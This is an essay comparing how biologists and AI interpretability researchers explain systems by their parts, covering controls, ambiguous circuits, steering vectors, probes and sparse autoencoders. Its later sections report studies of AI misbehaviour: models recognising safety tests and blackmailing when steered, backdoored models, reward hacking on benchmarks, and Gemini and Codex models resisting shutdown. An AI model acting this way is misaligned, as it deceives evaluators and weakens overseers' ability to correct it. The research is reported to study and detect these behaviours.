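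In the MELK case, three kinds of evidence seemed to agree, but each had its own flaw. RNA interference can hit the wrong genes, and the drug hit the wrong protein. *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required for cancer growth* attributes the high levels of MELK in tumours to their many dividing cells, which make more of the protein. However, Jangir, Patidar and colleagues (2026), in *The role of MELK in cancer*, still describe the protein's importance as disputed and dependent on context.

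### A radio and a microprocessor

In these cases biologists found their mistakes by using a better tool. Another way to test a method is to try it on a system that people already understand. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik did this as a thought experiment. His biologists buy many identical radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time to see which removals silence the music. They end up with a catalogue of important parts, but they can't repair a radio whose parts are all present but out of tune. Lazebnik complained that biologists lacked the quantitative language engineers use to describe how parts work together.

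In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a 1970s chip running three video games and analysed it with the standard methods of neuroscience. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games from starting. A neuroscientist might conclude from such a result that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games. But these transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game needs in order to start and the others don't. The removals correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but suggested the wrong function for them.

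*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers deliberately design computers in separate layers, so that the people who design transistors need not think about games. It would therefore be surprising if a single transistor had much to do with a game. In brains and neural networks, learning adjusts each part according to its effect on the whole system's performance, so the parts should correspond more closely to things in the world. As examples, the essay cites neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston and features that researchers can use to steer language models.

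This is a good reason to expect more from a trained network than from a chip, and the circuits for state capitals and rhymes support this expectation. But it doesn't justify trusting ablation to reveal what a part does. The "John" neuron in Llama matters for a question about the Gospels, but anyone who tested it only on such questions would misidentify its function, as with the Donkey Kong transistor.

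### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found active spots in its brain because it tested many spots without correcting for the number that would pass by chance. To avoid the same problem, geneticists use a strict threshold when looking for variants associated with height.

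*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a neural network with random weights as the equivalent of the dead salmon. Such a network has learned nothing, so an interpretability method should find nothing in it to explain. To test this, the paper used linear probes to predict from BERT's activity whether a film review was positive or negative. At every layer of the trained BERT, the probes did clearly better than guessing. Many researchers would report this as evidence that BERT represents sentiment.

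The paper then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on these copies also beat guessing, and the trained network's advantage over them was not statistically significant at any layer. This is probably because even a random network produces different patterns of activity for different words, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "terrible". BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, but a comparison with guessing could not have shown that it does.

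The same control can also support a finding. Researchers had reported that language models represent where places are on a map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* checked this in a small Pythia model by keeping its learned word vectors and randomizing the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The model does seem to compute some geographic information, though less than the probe's raw score suggests.

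The same paper collects similar results for methods other than probes. Sparse autoencoders have found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and even methods that rely on interventions can fit an algorithm to a network with random weights.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

There may be many ways to explain what a network has learned. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough for every possible circuit to be checked. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on.

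They ran each circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activity. XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" take different steps but always give the same answer. On average each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

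Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The usual test is to change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change in the neurons and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

Statisticians call this kind of problem non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one.

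These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that has little effect, which would hardly make them rival theories. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of a neuron has very little evidence to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. Language models perform many more tasks, which might reduce the number further. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so more complicated data does not eliminate the problem.

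An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows where the ambiguity comes from and how to remove it. A network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and its output is on if either of them is on. The table compares what the network does with what three candidate circuits predict. Any neuron left out of a circuit stays off.

| | Input off | Input on | Input off, A forced on | Input off, B forced on |
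|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | off | on | on | on |
| Circuit with A only | off | on | on | off |
| Circuit with B only | off | on | off | on |
| Circuit with A and B | off | on | on | on |

All three circuits get the first two columns right, so a researcher who checks only normal behaviour can't choose between them. Preferring small circuits rules out the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Forcing A and B on separately shows which circuit is correct. It is obvious which neurons to force in this network, but the paper calls finding the right interventions an open problem in large networks, where backup routes may operate only on some inputs.

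### Seven models of the lac repressor

Biologists face the same ambiguity in the best-understood circuit they have. Morrison, Razo-Mejia and Phillips (2021), in *Reconciling kinetic and thermodynamic models of bacterial transcription*, compared seven models of a gene with a single repressor. Some assume equilibrium and others follow each step as it happens. They also disagree about what the polymerase does when the repressor is absent. Yet for average expression they all lead to

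fold-change = 1 / (1 + ρK)

K is the rate at which repressors bind the operator divided by the rate at which they leave, so it grows with the number of repressors. The constant ρ stands for everything the model assumes about the polymerase. A model with K = 24 and ρ = 1 gives a fold-change of 0.04, and so does one with K = 48 and ρ = 0.5. If a cell has five times as many repressors, both models predict 0.008. Nobody can distinguish the two models by measuring average expression, however precisely. This is why the formula could predict the fold-change in 17 strains from one strain even though nobody knew which of the seven models was right.

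The models do predict different amounts of variation between identical cells. Morrison and colleagues divided the variance of messenger RNA counts from single cells by the mean count. If a gene makes RNA at random moments but at a steady average rate, this ratio is 1. If the polymerase must go through a cycle of steps for each RNA, production is more evenly spaced and the ratio falls below 1. The ratio was above 1 for all 18 unregulated promoters they looked at.

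That rules out the models with a cycle of steps, and the steady-rate model fits only if extra sources of variation are added. The same observation fits genes that work in bursts, making several RNAs in quick succession and then pausing. One bursting model has separate parameters for how fast a gene makes RNA during a burst and how quickly the burst ends, but the counts determine only the ratio of the two. Morrison and colleagues therefore switched to a simpler model whose parameters the data could determine. When they added the repressor to it, their rates for the repressor leaving the DNA were within a factor of two of those from a quite different experiment, which tracked single molecules. The agreement is good evidence that this part of the model describes something real.

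### When the choice matters

A biologist can predict average expression without choosing between the seven models, but has to choose to predict how many cells in a colony will have the gene on by accident, because that number depends on the variation between cells. When several explanations fit the evidence, it doesn't matter which is right for questions they all answer the same way.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation of a neural network may not need to be the only one, if it lets people predict and control the network. In physics, two formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and predict identical results, and physicists don't worry about which is true.

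For XOR, all 85 circuits predict the same output for every input, but some fail to predict what happens when someone removes a neuron. In the example with A and B, a researcher who believed in the circuit with only A would expect removing A to disable the behaviour, and would be wrong. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so circuits that agree on all the prompts tried so far may disagree even about the output for the next one.

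Whether an explanation is adequate can depend on its purpose, as a dispute described by Méloux and colleagues shows. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The output changes as expected, but the researcher has misidentified the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still be used to predict and control the model. That defence is reasonable if the goal is to steer the model, but not if the goal is to monitor it, because the pathway may be inactive when the model produces the behaviour on its own.

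The MELK drug, OTS167, also stops cancer cells growing in the laboratory whatever its target is. But doctors who chose patients because their tumours make a lot of MELK would be choosing them for the wrong reason, and nobody could predict the side effects of blocking an unidentified protein.

### Controls

Zebrafish researchers responded to the morpholino problem with a common set of rules. *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) recommends comparing embryos injected with a morpholino to mutants. If the two disagree, researchers should inject the morpholino into embryos that lack either the working gene or the site where the morpholino binds. Any defect it adds in those embryos is a side effect. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple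 way to remove the binding site, by making small changes to it in a part of the gene that does not code for protein. The gene should still work, so the embryo has nothing to compensate for.

It is still hard to prove that a mutation has removed all of a gene's function. RNA from the mother in the egg can also hide a mutation's effect on the embryo, and for some genes researchers can't breed mothers that lack the gene. For drugs, the matching control is to check whether the drug still works on cells without its target, as Lin and colleagues did. They recommend doing this before a drug reaches patients.

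Interpretability researchers could borrow this control. If they think a steering vector works through a certain feature, they can ablate the feature and steer again. If the behaviour still changes just as much, the vector works some other way.

Interpretability researchers also have controls that biologists lack. They can compare a result with results from randomized networks, whereas biologists cannot make a mouse with random genes. Twenty randomized networks are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level, and some kinds of randomization need no retraining and little computing. Researchers can also build networks whose algorithm they know. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did this to test a method for telling whether two networks work the same way. They wrote six algorithms for one task directly into transformers and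 made 100 variants of each. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks that used different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. The method can therefore detect broad differences, but it does not show what either network is doing.

Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on which of these controls a paper must include. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers have introduced most of them case by case. In zebrafish research, by contrast, Morcos and colleagues were already complaining in 2015 that reviewers insisted on mutants. *Dead Salmons* also asks researchers who can't narrow the evidence down to one circuit to report all the circuits that fit, or at least to state that there are others. Testing a method on random networks can reveal that it finds structure everywhere,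 but it can't replace this reporting, because it doesn't help researchers choose among 45,543 explanations of a network that has actually learned XOR.

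## How much must be understood before it is useful?

Biologists traced sickle-cell anaemia to a fault in one protein in the 1940s and 1950s, but regulators did not approve a gene-editing treatment for it until 2023. An explanation of a disease can be correct for decades without helping doctors treat anyone.

### Sickle-cell anaemia, 1949 to 2023

In 1949 Linus Pauling, Harvey Itano and colleagues put haemoglobin from patients with sickle-cell anaemia in an electric field. It moved differently from normal haemoglobin, so the fault had to be in the molecule. By 1957 Vernon Ingram had traced it to one amino acid, a valine where most people have glutamic acid.

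Doctors could do little with this knowledge. Nobody could change a base in a living person's DNA. A drug to stop the haemoglobin forming fibres was also hard to develop, because an adult has hundreds of grams of haemoglobin and the drug would have to bind much of it. One of the most effective treatments did not target haemoglobin at all. Young children with the disease often died of bacterial infections, and in a 1986 trial daily penicillin cut serious infections by 84%.

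The route to gene editing for sickle-cell disease began in 1948, when the paediatrician Janet Watson noticed that newborns with the disease have few sickled cells. Before birth, people make fetal haemoglobin, which doesn't contain the faulty part, and they switch to the adult kind over the first months of life. Some healthy adults never fully switch. So if doctors could turn fetal haemoglobin back on, they could treat the disease without correcting the mutation. Hydroxyurea, an old cancer drug, does this to some extent. In a 1995 trial it reduced attacks of severe pain by nearly half, though researchers still do not fully understand how it raises fetal haemoglobin.

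Biologists had to find out what turns fetal haemoglobin off before they could deliberately turn it on. In 2007 and 2008, genome-wide association studies linked fetal haemoglobin levels to variants in BCL11A, a gene for a transcription factor. Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and colleagues then reduced BCL11A in the cells that become red blood cells, and fetal haemoglobin rose. Disabling the gene throughout the body would be dangerous because the brain and immune system need it. But in 2013 Daniel Bauer and colleagues found that the variants lie in an enhancer that raises BCL11A's activity in developing red blood cells but isn't needed in certain immune cells.

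The treatment cuts this enhancer. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, edit them with CRISPR, use chemotherapy to clear the unedited cells from the bone marrow, and return the edited ones. The treatment leaves the sickle-cell mutation in place, but of the 30 patients whom the main trial had followed for long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain attack.

Much of the delay came from a lack of tools, since researchers only turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Funding also played a part, as sickle-cell disease has attracted far less research money per patient than cystic fibrosis, which affects fewer Americans. But even with CRISPR, a doctor in 1957 could at best have tried to repair the mutation itself, because nobody knew about BCL11A. The early explanation covered how the disease arises but not what determines which haemoglobin cells make. To fill that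 gap, researchers had to understand one gene and one enhancer, which is far less than a complete account of the red blood cell.

A drug designed around the original mechanism did worse. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold on to its oxygen, which should keep the fibres from forming. The US regulator approved the drug in 2019 because it raised patients' haemoglobin levels, which the regulator expected would benefit them. Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after further data suggested that patients who took it had more pain attacks and deaths, even though the mechanism was right and haemoglobin levels had risen.

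### Imatinib and resistance

Chronic myeloid leukaemia was an easier target. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that it had swapped material with another chromosome. Biologists later found that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that the combined gene makes an enzyme that constantly signals the cell to divide. Mice given the combined gene developed a similar leukaemia.

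Imatinib blocks BCR-ABL, the enzyme that drives chronic myeloid leukemia. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The US approved the drug in 2001, and in a later trial about 83% of the patients assigned to it were still alive after ten years. Most cancers depend on several mutations, so few later drugs have done as well by blocking one protein.

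Some patients relapsed, especially those whose disease was already advanced. When Mercedes Gorre, Charles Sawyers and colleagues examined the enzyme in nine of them, six had the same mutation, which changed one amino acid and kept imatinib from fitting. The drug had killed the cells whose enzyme it could block, and the mutants had multiplied. This is also strong evidence that imatinib works by blocking the enzyme, since a small change to the enzyme stops the drug from working. The MELK drug, OTS167, failed the equivalent test. Knowing the mechanism did not prevent resistance, but it helped chemists respond by using the shape of the mutant enzyme to design ponatinib, which blocks it too.

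### How much does genetic evidence help?

Sickle-cell anaemia and this leukaemia are famous because their treatments worked. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) gives a less selective comparison, using 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a drug development database. A pair counted as genetically supported if human genetic studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. About 7% of the pairs had this support, and programmes with it were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market.

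The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had the right gene, reaching 3.7 times for evidence from rare inherited diseases. It depended little on how large the genetic variant's effect was, as the example of statins would suggest.

The result is good evidence that causes matter, but it doesn't show that drug developers need the full mechanism. A genetic association can establish that a gene affects a disease without showing how, and Minikel and colleagues did not score programmes by how well anyone understood the steps between gene and disease. Companies also choose which targets to pursue, so supported programmes may differ from the others in ways unrelated to genetics. Most supported programmes still fail. If 9% of unsupported programmes succeed, a 2.6-fold advantage brings the rate for supported ones to about 23%.

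Some drugs were useful long before anyone knew how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it to treat pain and fever for seven decades before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which are involved in both. Later work explained why a small daily dose helps prevent blood clots. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, and platelets can't make a replacement.

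### Steering a model that recognizes tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested whether it could be tempted into misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, the rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one, so its score was weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

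Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition with a steering vector. The simplest way to make one is to run the model on two prompts that differ only in the relevant respect. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, gives the example of telling the model that what follows is either a fictional scenario or a real one. If a<sub>test</sub> and a<sub>real</sub> are the model's activities at some layer on the two prompts, the vector is

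v = a<sub>test</sub> − a<sub>real</sub>

During the safety test, researchers subtract αv from the activity x at that layer, where α sets the strength. When the vector v was computed from a single pair of prompts, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%.

Nobody had to know how the model recognizes tests, or which circuit connects that recognition to good behaviour. But while the 8% may show what the model does once the vector removes its suspicion, the vector may instead have contained something related to misbehaviour and caused the blackmail directly. The Google DeepMind researchers raise this second possibility but do not think it happened here.

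The choice of vector also mattered. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead to blackmail. Perhaps the model still suspected a test and no longer said so, or perhaps the vectors that did lead to blackmail had an additional effect. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* likewise reports that suppressing the relevant features increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases. Researchers who chose the vector that produced the most blackmail would be selecting for the result they were trying to measure. They have to choose a vector by how well it suppresses the model's recognition of the test, and accept whatever rate of misbehaviour follows.

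A fairer test of the method needs a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua has trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated, so that researchers can check whether steering restores the models' usual behaviour. The problem persists. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

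The same kind of simple steering failed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. So a direction that detects a behaviour may be useless for controlling it.

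### Where sparse autoencoders lost

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it tried to make them reproduce a model's activity more accurately with fewer active features. In a 2025 talk about the team's work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls not learning much from this. The scores improved, but nobody could say what an autoencoder with a given level of error was good for.

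The team learned more once it tested SAEs on specific tasks. Classifiers built from a few readable features generally did not handle unfamiliar text better than ordinary linear probes, though the team had expected them to. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen information, and they did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. One exception was classifying personal information, where a study by Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs had an advantage, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

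A probe has an advantage in these comparisons because researchers train it on labelled examples of the concept they want. An SAE has to represent everything in the model's activity at once, and its closest feature may match that concept only roughly. The SAE's advantage is that researchers don't have to think of a concept first, so it can lead them to concepts they weren't looking for.

Researchers studying why models make up facts found features that were active on familiar names and others that were active on unfamiliar ones. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar names, or say that it didn't know the answers to easy questions. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, although *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that the researchers had access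 to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Their task was therefore partly to search for those documents, and the training data of a model with a real hidden goal might not contain any.

### Explanations in plain English

Natural language autoencoders move discovery further from the study of mechanisms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activity vector in English, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The fully trained versions recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in activity, up from 30% to 40% after an initial stage of training on summaries of text.

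This method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker well before it wrote a Russian word. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in another language. They could fix the data without tracing a circuit.

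The descriptions can be wrong, though. For a passage about a historical dynasty, one might mention a king whom the passage doesn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the rhyme about the carrot, with matching changes elsewhere, and converted the edit into a steering vector. The model switched rhymes only about half the time. Descriptions this unreliable may be good enough for an auditor who needs ideas to test, but they would be a weak basis for reporting a model's reasoning when it did something harmful.

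### Probes and neurons at work

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, such as by copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three of the most capable open models on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The company found a direction in the models' activity that accompanies cheating by comparing average activity on simple, artificial coding examples. One of the internet texts that strongly activated this direction was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests.

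Probes for this signal caught cheating that another model missed when it read the written reasoning, and they worked on tasks well beyond their training data. Goodfire suggests using them to pause a training run or find a task that invites cheating. Training a model to avoid triggering the probes would be riskier, because it could favour models that cheat in ways the probes don't detect, much as imatinib favours cells with a mutated enzyme.

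Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require the training examples that probes need. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked in November what people can do with neurons, whether or not neurons are a network's natural parts. Working with open models, they had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neurons, again by both inputs and outputs, with no labelled examples.

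The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. This makes sense because each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream, and researchers can add that vector directly. Neurons are therefore most attractive when nobody has labelled examples or when training a separate tool would take too long.

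Shone and Dunlap also looked for the neurons responsible for backdoors and other hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately given to models. They compared each neuron in the retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. This is easier than auditing a model from scratch, because the auditor has a clean version for comparison.

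### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites disappointing progress and obstacles such as self-repair and the persistent error in SAEs. Models had also become harder to study because they now produce long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps. The researchers suspect that networks contain some readable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that most successes so far have come from the readable part.

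They now start from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and choose a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and allow about two weeks of open-ended exploration before checking whether it has produced anything useful.

In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Tracing circuits would have taken much more work and might have added nothing. However, Palisade,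 another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, but some of that work now describes a model's thinking at levels other than that of its smallest parts.

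The two teams give different reasons. Google DeepMind's researchers stress what the ambitious approach had failed to deliver, and how often simple methods were enough. Lindsey stresses a growing need to look inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers solved the Gemini shutdown case by reading the model's reasoning, but this will work in fewer cases if models write less of it down. Anthropic's team has also had to investigate what its models were thinking during real incidents, including attacks by the models on other people's computer systems.

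### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

A team that keeps only the projects that improve a task score may stop learning how models work. Methods that analyze a network's internals take more effort than prompting, so they will not seem worthwhile on any task that prompting can do, even if they have revealed something that will matter later. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

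The essay accepts that this might be true, and its authors disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They want some of the field to continue with it but think too many researchers already prefer it. They also point out that a task can measure understanding directly. For example, someone who claims to know why a model deceives people can try to find the smallest change to the prompt that stops the deception. This tests prediction, as in the second grade of success, and an explanation that can't pass is probably not worth much.

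Lindsey's team takes a slightly different approach, exploring a strange behaviour with whatever tools are available and using an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. The work on test recognition began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Google DeepMind's researchers agree that this approach has worked well, but attribute the success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

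Task scores can also be misleading. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models did worse on questions about the subject, so by that score the training had worked. But most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge, using something like a backdoor, and examining the neurons helped show how. A developer who relied on the score might release a model from which someone could recover the knowledge. Voxelotor's effect on haemoglobin levels was misleading in a similar way.

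Sickle-cell research partly supports both sides. In the 1980s, anyone comparing treatments by lives saved would have chosen penicillin over the study of haemoglobin genes, and for children who were ill at the time that would have been the right choice. But more work on penicillin would never have led to BCL11A. The researchers who found BCL11A were also guided by more than curiosity. Scientists had known since 1948 that fetal haemoglobin protects against the disease, and they could measure whether an intervention raised it. Raising fetal haemoglobin was close to what Google DeepMind's team means by a proxy task, except that the work took decades to produce results, and a two-week limit would have ended it long before then.

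Partial understanding is least useful for showing that something is absent. A probe that catches only some cheating is still valuable, as is a steering vector that exposes one bad behaviour, but neither can establish that a model has no hidden goal. Nanda describes that kind of certainty as one of interpretability's original hopes, and now considers it too narrow an aim for the field.

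## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures?

Biologists can predict how strongly the lac repressor will act in strains of bacteria they haven't measured, but they could not predict how three Runt molecules would act together on one fly gene. Both proteins bind DNA and repress genes, so the type of protein doesn't explain the difference. Systems theorists and philosophers of science have proposed several reasons why some systems are easier to take apart than others.

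### Rooms and cubicles

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, suggested that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within parts are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example was a building that loses no heat to the outside, with well-insulated walls between rooms and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room.

Suppose two rooms each have two cubicles, and heat crosses the partition between cubicles 100 times as easily as it crosses the wall between the rooms. The cubicles start at 30° and 10° in one room and at 20° and 0° in the other. If the cubicles in each room take three hours to come within about a tenth of a degree of each other, the rooms will take about two weeks to come within half a degree. On the first afternoon, someone can predict the temperatures in one room while ignoring the other. After that,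 the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

Simon thought evolution would tend to produce such systems because it can keep a part that works while it changes the rest. Opening a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would take about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting, because a thief can then solve one dial at a time. Training a network, by contrast, adjusts all the weights together, and the best value for one weight depends on the others, so there is less reason to expect separate parts that each work alone.

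*The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, a set of notes on Simon's essay, records a warning that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape our understanding. If so, biology's famous successes may partly reflect which systems happened to have it. Real systems also have connections that cut across their divisions, and Simon only hoped that these would matter less, according to *The architecture of complexity*, a commentary on the same essay.

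### Decomposition and localization

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how scientists discover mechanisms. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook apply two of Bechtel and Richardson's terms, decomposition and localization, to neural networks. Decomposition means dividing what a system does into simpler operations, and localization means assigning each operation to a part. In the lac operon, the operations include detecting lactose and blocking the enzyme's gene, and the repressor performs both.

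Researchers can correctly identify a part that a system needs for some task and still misunderstand how the system divides its work. Donkey Kong could not run without a particular transistor, but playing Donkey Kong was not one of the chip's basic operations.

Researchers can check a decomposition by rebuilding the system from the proposed operations. Kästner and Crook describe how Olah's group did this for neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the group could describe in a few sentences how it combines early filters into lines and lines into curves. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow this description, and its neurons responded to images much as the originals did. This is not conclusive, because different mechanisms can give similar responses, but a description that left out an essential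 step would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work.

### Stable causes and specific causes

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, calls a cause stable if its effect persists when background conditions change. Deleting a yeast gene is a stable cause in this sense if every strain needs the gene, but not if it is one of the 57 genes that only strain S288c or only strain Σ1278b needs.

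Woodward calls a cause specific if adjusting it selects among many possible effects, as changing a codon selects among amino acids. (Biologists also call a cause specific if it affects only one thing.) Many important causes are not specific in Woodward's sense. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses proteins that trigger the growth of a whole body part like a switch, permitting the growth but not directing it. PAX6 seems to act partly like this, since the mouse version of the gene made flies grow insect eyes rather than mouse eyes.

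The same distinction applies to steering a language model. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests acted like a switch, and researchers learned little from it about how the recognition works. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones was more informative, because the new features determined which capital the model named.

Parts that interact only weakly can still have backups. Woodward (2021), in *Causation and Mechanisms in Biology*, distinguishes redundancy from failures of modularity, in which changing one causal relationship inevitably disturbs others. The paired limb enhancers in mice are redundant but still modular, because biologists can delete either one and the other keeps working.

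### Six conditions to test

These ideas, together with the record of experiments in both fields, suggest six conditions that favour explaining a system by its parts:

1. The parts are identifiable, so that different reasonable methods find the same ones.
2. Modules interact weakly. Researchers can predict the effect of changing two of them from the effects of changing each alone.
3. A few causes have large effects, so that a short list of parts accounts for most of the behaviour.
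4. Interventions are clean, and researchers can combine them. A clean drug, for example, has no effect on cells that lack its target.
5. Effects are stable, so that the same change does the same thing in a new strain, tissue or kind of prompt.
6. Researchers fix their predictions before they see the results.

The last condition concerns how researchers work, not the system they study. Meeting it doesn't make an explanation correct, but without it researchers may adjust an explanation until it fits.

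The table scores ten biological cases. "Advance prediction" means that researchers committed themselves to an expectation before the decisive test.

| Case | Clear parts | Weak interactions | Few large causes | Clean, combinable interventions | Stable effects | Advance prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lac repressor | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | numerical predictions, mostly close |
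| BCL11A enhancer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | effective treatment |
| BCR-ABL and imatinib | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | effective treatment, some resistance |
| Sea urchin embryo | yes | no | partly | partly | partly | partly | correct on/off patterns |
| Essential genes in two yeast strains | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | 94% agreement, exceptions unexplained |
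| Mouse limb enhancers | yes | yes | no | yes | no | partly | single deletions misled |
| Runt on a fly enhancer | yes | no | yes | partly | no | yes | predictions failed |
| Height | partly | partly | no | no | partly | yes | prediction without explanation |
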